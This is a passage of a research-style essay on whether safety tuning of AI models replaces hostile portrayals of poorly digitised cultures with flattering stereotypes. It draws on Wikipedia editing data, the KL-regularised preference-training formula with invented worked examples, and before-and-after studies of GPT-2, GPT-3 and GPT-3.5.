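# Positive stereotypes of under-documented cultures in safety-tuned AI models

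## What is claimed, and what would count as a fix

Positive stereotypes in AI output are favourable generalisations that a text or image model applies to people because of their group, such as calling the people "resilient", their town "vibrant" or their region's heritage "rich". The concern is greatest for cultures whose members have put little text or imagery of their own online, because a model then relies mostly on outsiders' accounts. In an invented example, a hostile sentence about a highland market town might read, "The town is poor and violent, and its backward people live on foreign aid." A celebratory replacement might read, "The town is a vibrant tapestry of ancient traditions, home to a proud and resilient people." The second sentence is kinder, but neither mentions what the market sells or what the townspeople argue about, and someone who had never been there could have written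 both.

Developers first train a base model only to predict text or images from a very large collection. All later training is called post-training. In this stage, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and raters judge its answers so that developers can steer it towards the ones people prefer. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to stop harmful or offensive output. Some researchers suspect that this tuning turns hostile sentences into celebratory ones. But most of what a model can draw on about a given people comes from the original collection, so it matters who wrote it.

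### Who wrote the record

Wikipedia is the part of the online record for which good counts exist. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (2014) sorted edits to articles about places by the region the edits came from. About 75 per cent of the edits to articles about Europe, Oceania and North America came from inside the region, compared with about 25 per cent for Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. A second post that month, *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* (2014), put Sub-Saharan Africa alone at 16 per cent, and added that South Africa, Uganda, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zimbabwe raise even that figure. The University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* reported more editors in the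 Netherlands than in all of Africa.

The gap has not closed since the 2014 counts. In 2025 a spokeswoman for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, told SciDev.Net that 2 per cent of Wikipedia's editors are from Africa (*African science and tech ‘missing’ from Wikipedia*, 2025).

Editors in Sub-Saharan Africa made 67 per cent of their edits to articles about their own region, not far below the European share, so lack of interest does not explain this. But there are very few of these editors, and the Oxford Internet Institute warned that even a modest flow of edits from elsewhere could outnumber theirs. Poor internet access is only one cause. Existing articles also attract further editing and translation, while volunteers may assume that a region with few articles has no readers. Wikipedia also depends on published sources, and Job Mwaura, a researcher in cultural anthropology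 in Munich, told SciDev.Net that foreign-owned journals do not favour knowledge from the continent and that many governments and universities underfund research.

According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), the 53 African languages with an active Wikipedia together account for under 5 per cent of its articles, roughly the same share as German alone. Figures from outside Wikipedia are rougher but show the same pattern. The report puts African languages at less than 0.5 per cent of a large web corpus. *Africa-Papers* (2026), which introduces a collection of African scholarship for training models, puts such scholarship at under 0.5 per cent of the academic text that models usually learn from. It also asserts that Western web text shows Africa disproportionately through crisis reporting, humanitarian appeals and conflict studies. This is plausible, but the paper is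 also promoting its own collection. All of this is hard to check against current commercial models because, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out, companies have stopped disclosing what their training collections contain.

All these numbers are indirect measures of how much of the text about a culture comes from insiders (people who belong to it) and how much from outsiders. Editors are counted by location, so a Nigerian in London counts as foreign and a foreign aid worker in Lagos counts as local. Language is also an imperfect guide, because many Africans write in English, French or Portuguese. In this report, a "poorly digitised culture" is one whose members have put so little online that most of the available material about it is by outsiders. The figures make it very likely that many African cultures fit this description, but they do not show which ones. A large language community in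 South Africa may have put far more online than a small one in Chad.

### The case against praise

In their psychology review *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*, Czopp and colleagues (2015) define a positive stereotype as a "subjectively favorable" belief about a social group. They argue that such stereotypes last partly because they are compliments. A deficit portrayal, which is opposite in tone, shows a group mainly through poverty, violence, backwardness or need of help.

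Several other terms describe faults a portrayal can have whatever its tone. Essentialising means treating a trait as part of what members of a group are by nature, as in "Highlanders are born traders", which essentialises without exoticising. Flattening means showing a varied group through a few repeated features, whether or not anyone thinks those features are inborn. Exoticism presents a culture as attractive because it is strange, ancient or colourful to an outsider. A travel page filled with masks and drums flattens and exoticises a culture without making any claim about its members' nature.

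Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, found this pattern in AI output. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describe imaginary people, then identified the words that distinguished each group from a default group (White people, or men). For several of the non-White groups, those words included "culture", "traditional", "proud" and "heritage". The objection is that these words, though not insults, define a person by ancestry, whereas the descriptions of White people tended to use ordinary words such as "good". The study looked at broad racial categories and American stereotypes, so it offers useful vocabulary for discussing poorly digitised cultures but only indirect evidence about them.

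Literary critics had made the same complaint about human authors decades earlier. Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) traced how European scholars and writers portrayed Asia and the Middle East. Many early enthusiasts, he wrote, "overvalued" the Orient for its spirituality, its stability and its "primitivity". Almost without exception, a reaction followed in which the Orient seemed backward and barbaric. Said argued that both views rested on an unequal comparison with Europe, and that the resulting scholarship reduced the Orient to "a kind of human flatness". In one of his examples, Thomas Carlyle defended Mohammed against old slanders and made him a hero, but did so to illustrate his own ideas about heroism, with no interest in the time and place in which Mohammed lived.

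Said described a swing from praise to contempt, the reverse of the change that people suspect in AI models. He therefore supports the idea that praise and contempt can be part of the same view of a people, but he doesn't predict which will come first. The peoples he discussed also had long written traditions, which European scholars knew and used for their own purposes. Insiders can hold such views too. In *Orientalism and orientalism in reverse*, Sadik Jalal al-’Azm used Said's argument to criticise Arab academics and left-wing intellectuals who became enamoured of Islam after the Iranian revolution.

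*How to Write about Africa* (2005), a satire by the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina, is closer to the present subject. According to the *London Review of Books*, he was responding to an Africa issue of the magazine *Granta* that he hated for leaving Africans out of the conversation. In mock advice to a foreign author, Wainaina says to treat the continent as one country, keep descriptions "romantic and evocative and unparticular", and leave out rice, beef and wheat. Ordinary domestic scenes are taboo, and African characters should revolve around the foreign hero and make him look good. His stock figures include starving refugees and an Ancient Wise Man who is "close to the Earth". The essay's best-known line is that Africa "is to be pitied, worshipped or dominated". Wainaina includes worship because, in his view, a writer needs no more knowledge to worship Africa than to pity it. The satire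 records what one well-read insider had seen often enough to parody, but it doesn't measure how common these portrayals are.

The most quoted version of the argument comes from the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *The Danger of a Single Story* (2009). She said that a people shown "as one thing, as only one thing, over and over again" become that thing. She held that the trouble with stereotypes is mainly that they are incomplete, rather than untrue, and that which story becomes definitive depends on who has the power to tell it. She had no single story of America because she had read so many American novelists.

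The single story Adichie describes in her talk is almost entirely one of pity and catastrophe, so people who cite it against flattering clichés, as many often do, are making an inference. She also shows that a favourable trait can begin a second story, when she wishes her mother had told her that their servant's family was hardworking as well as poor. She even speaks of the "incredible resilience" of Nigerians. The phrase isn't a cliché there because of the details around it: a failed government, a publisher who left a bank job, a lawyer challenging a passport law and a hair braider starting a business. Filtering out the word "resilient" would therefore not address her concern.

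### Four measures and four outcomes

These writers' objections concern tone, variety, accuracy and role. *Tone* is how favourable a portrayal is. *Variety* is how much portrayals of the same group differ from one another. If a model describes a hundred residents of the highland town, they might include a dentist, a bored teenager and a crooked councillor, or they might all be proud weavers. *Accuracy* is whether the portrayals are true. *Role* is whether group members act or are acted upon, so a story in which a visiting doctor saves the village scores badly on role even if every villager in it is charming.

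Tone is by far the easiest of the four to measure, since software can score the sentiment of thousands of texts in minutes. Accuracy is the hardest. For a poorly digitised culture, usually only an insider can judge it, because the same outsiders wrote both the training text and the reference works a checker would consult. Improvement on one measure can also come with decline on another. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that when language models matched a culture's preferences more closely, their answers became markedly less diverse and shifted towards the majority view. A model might therefore represent the typical member of a culture more accurately but everyone else less well.

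Calling a portrayal better also requires stating what it is being compared with. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) set out what this involves for erasure, the harm of leaving out a group or its perspective. They argue that anyone who alleges erasure has to identify who or what is missing, which output it is missing from, and the unjust pattern that the output repeats. They must also name the knowledge the output ought to reflect and describe an alternative that would repeat the pattern less. In the highland example, the alternative might be a paragraph on the cattle trade, the new secondary school and a dispute over water rights. The required knowledge need not be in the training data, so scarce data may explain a thin portrait without excusing it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system trained only on English, whose users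 may still reasonably expect it to know what people have written in other languages about their own traditions.

With the measures in hand, four outcomes of safety tuning or of a diversity rule become distinguishable.

| Outcome | Tone | Variety | Accuracy | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | improves | improves | improves | improves |
| Inversion | improves | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
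| Mask | improves only where the group is named | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Overcorrection | may improve | rises, including where it does not belong | falls | may go either way |

A fix would improve the tone by removing unearned hostility, but it would not require constant praise. Adichie says that Africa has immense catastrophes, and a portrayal that hid them would be less accurate, even if its tone were better.

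The mask depends on a difference between the associations a model shows when a prompt names a group (overt) and those it shows when the prompt only implies the group, for instance through dialect (covert). *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), a study of debate-style writing by several models, reports something similar and concludes that alignment "reduces overt toxicity but does not prevent biased storytelling". The models avoided slurs but, in most combinations of model and language, still gave Arabs the conservative side in over 80 per cent of stereotyped debates on women's rights. This is not quite a mask in the table's sense, because the groups appear by name and only the vocabulary is polite.

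In 2024, critics accused Google's Gemini image generator of overcorrection. Overcorrection can follow from any diversity intervention, meaning a rule, prompt change or training step that makes an image generator show people of varied ethnicity or sex. The same model may well produce different outcomes for different groups, or different outcomes in text and in pictures.

### The two claims

The first claim is that tuning makes the tone favourable. Cheng and colleagues suspected this. In GPT-3.5's output, the words "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of Black characters, and "independent" only of women, which looks like an attempt to counter old stereotypes. They also noted that the criterion closest to stereotyping in a rating guide OpenAI had published was "Denigrates a protected class", which would not rule out compliments. But they drew no firm conclusion, because OpenAI had not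 released its methods, and they listed other possible explanations. One is that people's ethnic stereotypes have become less negative, so a model may simply be reproducing its sources.

Wainaina's 2005 essay lends some support to that rival explanation. Long before anyone was tuning chatbots, it presented "rich heritage" as a cliché of conservationists. Outsiders had already written about sunsets and wise elders as well as famines, so a base model could have learned to gush from their writing, without safety training. Examining only a finished model can't show which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare the same model before and after tuning, on the same prompts.

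The second claim is that the change of tone leaves the flattening unchanged. Cheng and colleagues call it "insufficient to replace negative language with positive language". Whether tuned models do only that is an empirical question. The claim would be false for a given town if the tuned model's hundred residents were more varied than the base model's, truer to the town according to people who live there, and more often the ones making the decisions. The claim could also understate the problem, if tuning rewarded a handful of safe compliments so strongly that the portraits grew more alike than before. Average sentiment could rise in any of these cases.

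## How safety tuning could change the tone of a portrayal without adding knowledge

Post-training mostly changes how often a model gives each of the answers it could already have given, rather than teaching it new facts. Suppose the pretraining data about a highland market town contained plenty of contempt, plenty of gushing praise and very little written by the people who live there. Post-training could make the model much more polite about the town by favoring the praise, without adding to what the model knows.

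### From raters' choices to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers to prompts. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

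The gap between two scores represents the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. At a gap of zero, raters split evenly. At a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and at a gap of 3, about 95 per cent.

A model trained only to maximize the reward model's score can end up giving odd answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A number called β sets the penalty's weight.

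When the balance between score and penalty is as good as it can be, the reward minus β times that logarithm must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives the standard result:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 100 per cent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes the training as "exponentially tilting" the base model by the reward. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the reward changes it. The "base" in the formula is the model at the start of this last step, which for InstructGPT had already been trained to imitate the contractors' examples.

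### An invented example

Suppose that when a model is asked about the town, half its answers are hostile, 45 per cent are celebratory clichés, and 5 per cent contain a specific detail that an insider would recognise, such as the dispute over water rights. Raters dislike the hostile answers and have no preference between the other two kinds, so the rewards are −2, +1 and +1. Let β be 1.

Multiplying the hostile share by exp(−2), or 0.135, turns 50 into 6.8. Multiplying each of the other two shares by 2.718 turns 45 into 122.3 and 5 into 13.6. Dividing each result by the total of 142.7 gives the second row below. The other rows repeat the calculation with only the rewards changed.

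| Invented case, β = 1 | Hostile | Cliché | Insider detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Raters indifferent between cliché and detail (−2, +1, +1) | 5% | 86% | 10% |
| Raters slightly prefer the cliché (−2, +1.5, +1) | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Insiders prefer the detail (−2, +1, +3) | 3% | 53% | 44% |

(Rounding makes the second row add up to 101.)

When raters are indifferent between clichés and insider detail, training reduces hostile answers from one in two to one in twenty, so sentiment scores would improve greatly. The share of answers with insider detail roughly doubles, because they replace some of the hostile ones. But clichés still outnumber insider detail nine to one, as they did before training.

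Stronger tuning, with β lowered to 0.5, nearly eliminates hostility but leaves the other two kinds at 90 and 10 per cent, and lowering β further doesn't change those shares. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions whatever β is. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem to the same effect.

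The formula also multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. If the base model has no chance of mentioning the water dispute, because nobody who knew about it wrote anything that reached the training data, then no reward will make the tuned model mention it.

### What the raters know

It may be too generous to assume that raters are indifferent between cliché and detail. A rater who has never been to the town cannot tell a true sentence about its water rights from an invented one, whereas "vibrant tapestry" sounds right and offends nobody. The third row shows the result if such raters choose the cliché 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of half a point. Clichés then outnumber details by about fifteen to one. If β is also cut to 0.5, details fall to 4 per cent of answers, a smaller share than before training.

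There is good evidence that raters prefer familiar answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When answers are otherwise equally good, training on such ratings raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. Common answers therefore become more likely relative to rare ones.

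With α at 0.57 and β at 1, the ratio of cliché to detail in the example would rise from nine to one to about thirty-one to one, and the share of details would fall to 3 per cent. These figures show only the direction of the change, because Zhang and colleagues fitted that α to average probabilities per word fragment, not to whole kinds of answer. Their raters were also judging general-purpose answers, not portrayals of cultures. Raters' lean towards typical answers could well be stronger for a poorly digitised culture, because they would know less about it.

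Even a small lean in the reward can greatly change how likely a model is to give one answer over another. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before tuning makes the higher-scoring one about 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable as the other in the ideal solution. Reward models also add distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces their reliance on surface features to their training data and concludes that standard pipelines magnify subtle quirks in that data.

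It therefore matters who the raters are. Nineteen of InstructGPT's contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, two as Black or of African descent, and none as Indigenous. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters were more likely to be White and American, and the researchers argued that groups affected by a model should be among the people rating it. The pool has widened since. ChatGPT users in 193 countries could send feedback by January 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). But a wider pool is not necessarily better informed, since a rater in Manila may be as much an outsider to the highland town as a rater in Ohio.

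Replacing human judges with AI might not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models used as judges favour text they find easy to predict, and finds that post-training barely changes this preference. Insider detail about a culture with little text online is likely to be hard to predict.

In the fourth row of the table, the raters are insiders. They prefer the specific answer to the cliché 88 per cent of the time, and its share rises to 44 per cent. To catch up with a cliché that starts out nine times as common, the specific answer must win 90 per cent of comparisons when β is 1, but only 75 per cent when β is 0.5. A small β therefore amplifies the raters' preferences, whether these reflect knowledge or ignorance. Using insiders gives the most hopeful of these results, but the base model must still sometimes produce the specific answer.

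It is hard to check whether real raters reward compliments to cultures. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports no known public preference dataset that both identifies its raters and contains answers with markers of race or gender, so it built one using simulated raters with planted biases. Its starting model signed answers with names from each group equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training. The same design would work for comparing celebratory answers about a culture with specific ones.

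### Other routes to the same sentence

Perhaps the simplest alternative explanation is a one-sided rule. Cheng and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's rating guide discouraged denigrating a group but did not rule out compliments. The instructions for InstructGPT's raters did include truthfulness and sensitivity to readers outside the United States, but raters can enforce truth only where they can check it. These instructions were for the final evaluation. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first.

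Other companies' published aims had the same slant. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) lists the targets of ChatGPT's safety training as hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Meta's list for its Llama 2 model included "hateful and harmful activities", and Google's policy for search suggestions covered derogatory ones. "Highlanders are a proud and resilient people" would probably be acceptable under all of these. These rules date from several model generations ago, however, and newer ones may treat compliments differently.

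Raters may also prefer cheerful answers whatever the subject. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 prefer an affirmative tone, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. If so, a model would describe the town favorably for the same reason it praises a user's business plan, and culture would have little to do with it.

Refusals can raise the average tone without making any single answer warmer. If the invented model refused instead of giving its hostile answers, the remaining answers would be 90 per cent cliché and 10 per cent detail, the same split that preference training approaches as β shrinks. Leidinger and Rogers measure refusal and positivity separately, which is useful because Llama 2 refused most of their prompts, while another model, Starling, seldom refused and gave the most positive answers.

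Developers can also filter the data before training starts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that Ngo and colleagues removed documents that a model associated with harmful phrases. The model they then trained produced less harmful text but performed slightly worse overall. The paper also cites Xu and colleagues' finding that efforts to reduce toxicity can make models worse with text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the data. A careless filter could therefore remove some of the little that insiders have written about their culture.

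Finally, the gushing may come directly from travel and promotional writing in the collection, as Wainaina's satire suggests. This explanation is compatible with the others, since tuning could push the invented model towards clichés only because 45 per cent of its answers were already clichés.

These routes leave different traces.

| Route | Before tuning | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for familiar praise | Hostility common | Clichés gain on specific detail during preference training |
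| Rules against negative generalisations only | Hostility common | Even accurate criticism of a people becomes rare, while criticism of roads or ministries survives |
| General liking for an affirmative tone | Hostility common | Praise rises just as much for Norwegians, or for a brand of kettle |
| Refusals | Hostility common | More non-answers, while the remaining answers are no warmer than before |
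| Filtered training data | Hostility already rare | Unusual prompts bring little of it back |
| Promotional writing in the data | Clichés already common | Much the same clichés before and after tuning |

Comparing a base model with a finished one can distinguish the last two routes from the rest. Distinguishing the first four from each other also requires a count of refusals, a control group not seen as exotic, and ideally a copy of the model saved between imitation and preference training. Without that copy, researchers can't tell whether the raters favoured the compliments or the contractors wrote them into the examples the model imitated.

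When Leidinger and Rogers removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, toxic stereotyping increased sharply across the models they tested. This is evidence that filtering is not the full explanation, because it suggests that much of the hostility remained in the models and that tuning suppressed it in ordinary use. But they tested only seven fairly small models, and most of the groups were broad, such as "Africans" or whole nationalities.

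### Why this proves only that it could happen

This result depends on the invented starting shares. If they were swapped, so that 40 per cent of answers contained insider detail and 10 per cent were clichés, the same indifferent raters would produce a model that gave insider detail in 76 per cent of its answers. With those shares, safety tuning would look like a fix. A low starting share of detail is plausible for a poorly digitised culture, but it has to be measured case by case.

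The formula is also idealised, since it describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, and real training may stop well short. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that most methods keep the KL penalty, some drop it, and one periodically resets the starting point to a more recent version of the model. Keeping the penalty does not guarantee variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only works against a tendency to settle on a few answers, and that it needs careful adjustment.

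A more serious gap is that the example gives the reward model settled scores for answers about the town, though few raters, if any, will have compared two such answers. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, at least 96 per cent of them in English. Its score for a sentence about highland water rights would be an extrapolation from quite different subjects, and we cannot predict the direction of that extrapolation from the example's arithmetic.

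Tuning also does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that preference training has been shown to reduce variety, but finds that training on example answers can increase or reduce it, depending on the model and the data. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared base and tuned versions of several models on social dilemmas set in many countries, such as whether a guest should start eating before the host. Tuning made Llama, and to a lesser degree Qwen, more likely to put a person's own preference above the local custom, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor the custom. The study measured choices between two actions, not descriptions of people, but its results are a reason not to expect all tuning to have the same effect.

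## Models compared before and after tuning

GPT-2, a base model, was released by OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI trained it to continue text, using web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, and did not tune it to respond to users in any particular way. Its output about foreign peoples is therefore a fair sample of what a model of that period learned before any tuning for politeness.

Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, had GPT-2 continue prompts such as "The French people are" 100 times for each of 193 nationalities. They scored the stories with VADER, a program that rates a text by the emotional charge of its words, from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The control prompt "The people are", which names no nationality, gave a baseline score of about 0.30.

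Stories about the countries with the most internet users scored 0.495 on average, and those about the countries with the fewest scored 0.176. South Sudan scored lowest, at −0.728, and the adjectives GPT-2 used most often in its stories were "illegal", "serious", "dead", "desperate" and "poor". France scored highest, with "good", "important" and "best" among its most common adjectives. The South Sudan stories are a crude deficit portrayal, and they were more negative than press coverage. Venkit and colleagues used the same program to score 50 English-language news articles from or about each country, and South Sudan's articles averaged 0.169. Across the five lowest-scoring countries, GPT-2's stories scored about 0.83 lower than the articles. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, since completing "The South Sudanese people are" usually means generalising about a whole people, which most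 news articles don't do.

The internet figures are a poor measure of how well digitised a country is, because Venkit and colleagues grouped countries by their total number of internet users, which depends heavily on population. Finland and San Marino have few users in total, yet they were among the five countries GPT-2 wrote about most favourably. Scores also fell with national income, from 0.254 for rich countries to 0.089 for poor ones, and the study does not separate income from internet use. France, the highest-scoring single country, got 0.375, which is below the 0.495 average of the group with the most internet users. These figures can't both be averages of the same scores, so the direction of the gap between internet groups is more trustworthy than its size.

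Venkit and colleagues also put the words "hopeful" and "hardworking" in front of each nationality and generated the stories again, to try to reduce stereotyping. South Sudan's tone score rose from −0.728 to 0.170. The score for the group of countries with the fewest internet users rose from 0.176 to 0.400, while the score for the group with the most fell to 0.351. GPT-2 gained no knowledge of South Sudan between the two runs. Venkit and colleagues count the result as a reduction in stereotyping, but they measured only tone, and "hardworking South Sudanese people" is itself a positive stereotype.

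### The same countries with a chatbot

A year later, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) came closest to repeating the earlier work on a tuned model in *Quite Good, but Not Enough*. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) three questions about each of 195 nationalities, in English and in Chinese: what stereotypes people have about the nationality, what we know about its people, and what their strengths and weaknesses are. They then rescored the old GPT-2 stories with their own software to put both models' scores on the same scale.

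On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, GPT-2's stories averaged 0.778, while ChatGPT's English answers to "What do we know about X people?" averaged 0.996. Average hate-speech scores fell from 0.112 to 0.006 or less. Even when the question asked outright for stereotypes, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.82 to 0.87, still more positive than GPT-2's stories. An average of 0.996 leaves almost no room for differences between countries, so on this measure an answer about Chad would be about as positive as one about Canada.

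Zhu and colleagues also noticed that, for nearly every country, GPT-2's 100 stories included both very hostile and very favourable ones. Favourable text about these countries was therefore available before tuning, and ChatGPT's answers to the open question no longer included the hostile end of the range. One would expect this from the formula for preference training, though other explanations fit too.

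The study does not establish whether the portrayals became more varied. It measured vocabulary richness as the proportion of different words in each stretch of 32, and ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-2 on the open question (about 0.87 against 0.83) but not on the other two. Zhu and colleagues take a richer vocabulary as a sign of less stereotyping, but a stereotyped phrase such as "a vibrant tapestry of ancient traditions" repeats no words. The measure also does not show how similar the text about Mali is to the text about Niger.

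The study also had three annotators with linguistics degrees judge ChatGPT's Chinese answers to the stereotype question. With the names of the nationalities removed, they picked the friendliest and the most offensive answer from each set of four. They tended to judge answers about African countries as more offensive. Countries with higher income per head, human development and reported happiness tended to get friendlier answers. Zhu and colleagues also tested the number of internet users, but it did not correlate consistently with the judges' ratings.

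The paper interprets this as hostility surviving under a friendly surface, and it does sound like that, but ChatGPT was asked about other people's stereotypes. If many people do hold ugly stereotypes about Chad, an accurate answer will be unpleasant to read. The judges didn't rate any answers to the open question, the one that resembles an ordinary request for a description.

A bigger problem here is that GPT-2 and ChatGPT differ in size, training data and date as well as tuning. Their tasks also differed, since GPT-2 continued a sentence and ChatGPT answered a question. The comparison shows that OpenAI's models described poor countries much more favorably in 2023 than in 2019, but it can't show that tuning caused the change.

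### Naming a group and only implying it

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are a closer pair. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared the two models' overt and covert associations. The prompts for overt associations named Black or white people, while those for covert associations quoted someone writing in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, without mentioning race.

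Their method, matched guise probing, adapts an old linguistics technique in which researchers play recordings of the same content in two languages or dialects and ask listeners what they think of each speaker. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standardised American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each version in an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to choose each adjective from a list as the next word.

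For every pair of tweets, the researchers divided the adjective's probability after the dialect version by its probability after the standard version, and took the logarithm. If "lazy" had a probability of 2 in 1,000 after the dialect version and 1 in 1,000 after the standard version, the ratio would be 2 and its logarithm about 0.69. The average over all the pairs is the adjective's association with the dialect. A positive average means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. A second test used unmatched tweets, which are less controlled but reflect that people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The overt test followed the same steps with words for race in place of the tweets.

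The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the five traits that best described various ethnic groups. Other people had since rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2, with "cruel" at −1.81 and "brilliant" at 1.86. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the ratings of each model's top five adjectives, giving stronger associations more weight.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
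|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Average favourability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Average favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

After tuning, the associations went from mildly unfavourable to strongly favourable when the prompt named Black people. They barely changed when it only quoted the dialect, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the averages for the two kinds of prompt grew from 0.9 points to 2.1. This is the clearest example of superficial improvement in the research on tuning, because tone improved only where the group was named.

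The null result for dialect does not rule out a modest improvement, because the test statistics imply only about 18 measurements for the two models together. But an improvement large enough to matter would have been noticeable, since GPT-3.5's covert associations were still more negative than any stereotype the human surveys recorded, including the one from 1933.

"Musical" is the only adjective in both overt lists. It was also among the top five traits that Americans chose for African Americans in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. Compliments replaced the insults around it, but the old stereotype remained. Two of the new compliments, "artistic" and "imaginative", fit that stereotype. The scores are also relative, so "brilliant" heads the list because GPT-3.5 linked it more strongly to Black people than to white people. Cheng and colleagues found with their imaginary characters that a portrayal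 can single people out in this way while being entirely positive. In GPT-4, a later tuned model, "musical" dropped out of the top five, though "passionate" and "artistic" remained.

In another experiment, Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to match occupations to the people who wrote the tweets. Singer, musician and comedian were among the jobs most strongly linked to the dialect, along with cook, soldier and guard, while psychologist, professor and economist were linked to standard English. GPT-3.5 linked the dialect to entertainment especially strongly. A model that calls people musical when asked about them may therefore associate them with jobs on the stage and not at a university, which harms them even if nobody objects to being called musical.

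In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet, the models chose to convict 68.7 per cent of the time for dialect tweets and 62.1 per cent for standard ones. These figures pool tuned and untuned models, so they illustrate the possible effects of covert associations but don't show how tuning changed those associations.

### What else separates the two models

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 doesn't quite isolate the effect of human feedback, though Hofmann and colleagues treat it as if it does. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3.5's data runs to about 2021, according to Zhu and colleagues, so the newer model must also have learned from newer text. Comparing finished models also can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers contractors wrote.

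Model size could also explain the pattern in the table. Across the twelve model versions that Hofmann and colleagues examined, larger ones likewise showed less prejudice when the prompt named the race and more when it only implied it. The effects of size and tuning are hard to separate because the largest models in the set were also the tuned ones.

The paper's own list of overt adjectives is the evidence that least fits the causal claim. RoBERTa and T5 are older models from Facebook and Google that had no training on human feedback. RoBERTa's top five adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "musical", "radical", "loud" and "artistic", and T5's were "radical", "passionate", "musical", "artistic" and "ambitious". On average, these are more favourable than the adjectives in any of the human surveys. GPT-2, which also had no such training, gave "dirty", "suspicious", "radical", "persistent"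 and "aggressive". Models not trained on human feedback can therefore produce either flattering or hostile associations.

One possible reason is filtering. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove much of the openly racist text before training, citing T5's data as an example, but don't screen for covert prejudice, so it remains. Another possibility, suggested by Cheng and colleagues, is that people's stereotypes may have softened. Either way, untuned models already used these words, so it seems more likely that feedback made them more common in GPT-3.5 than that it introduced them.

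### Tuning one model and changing nothing else

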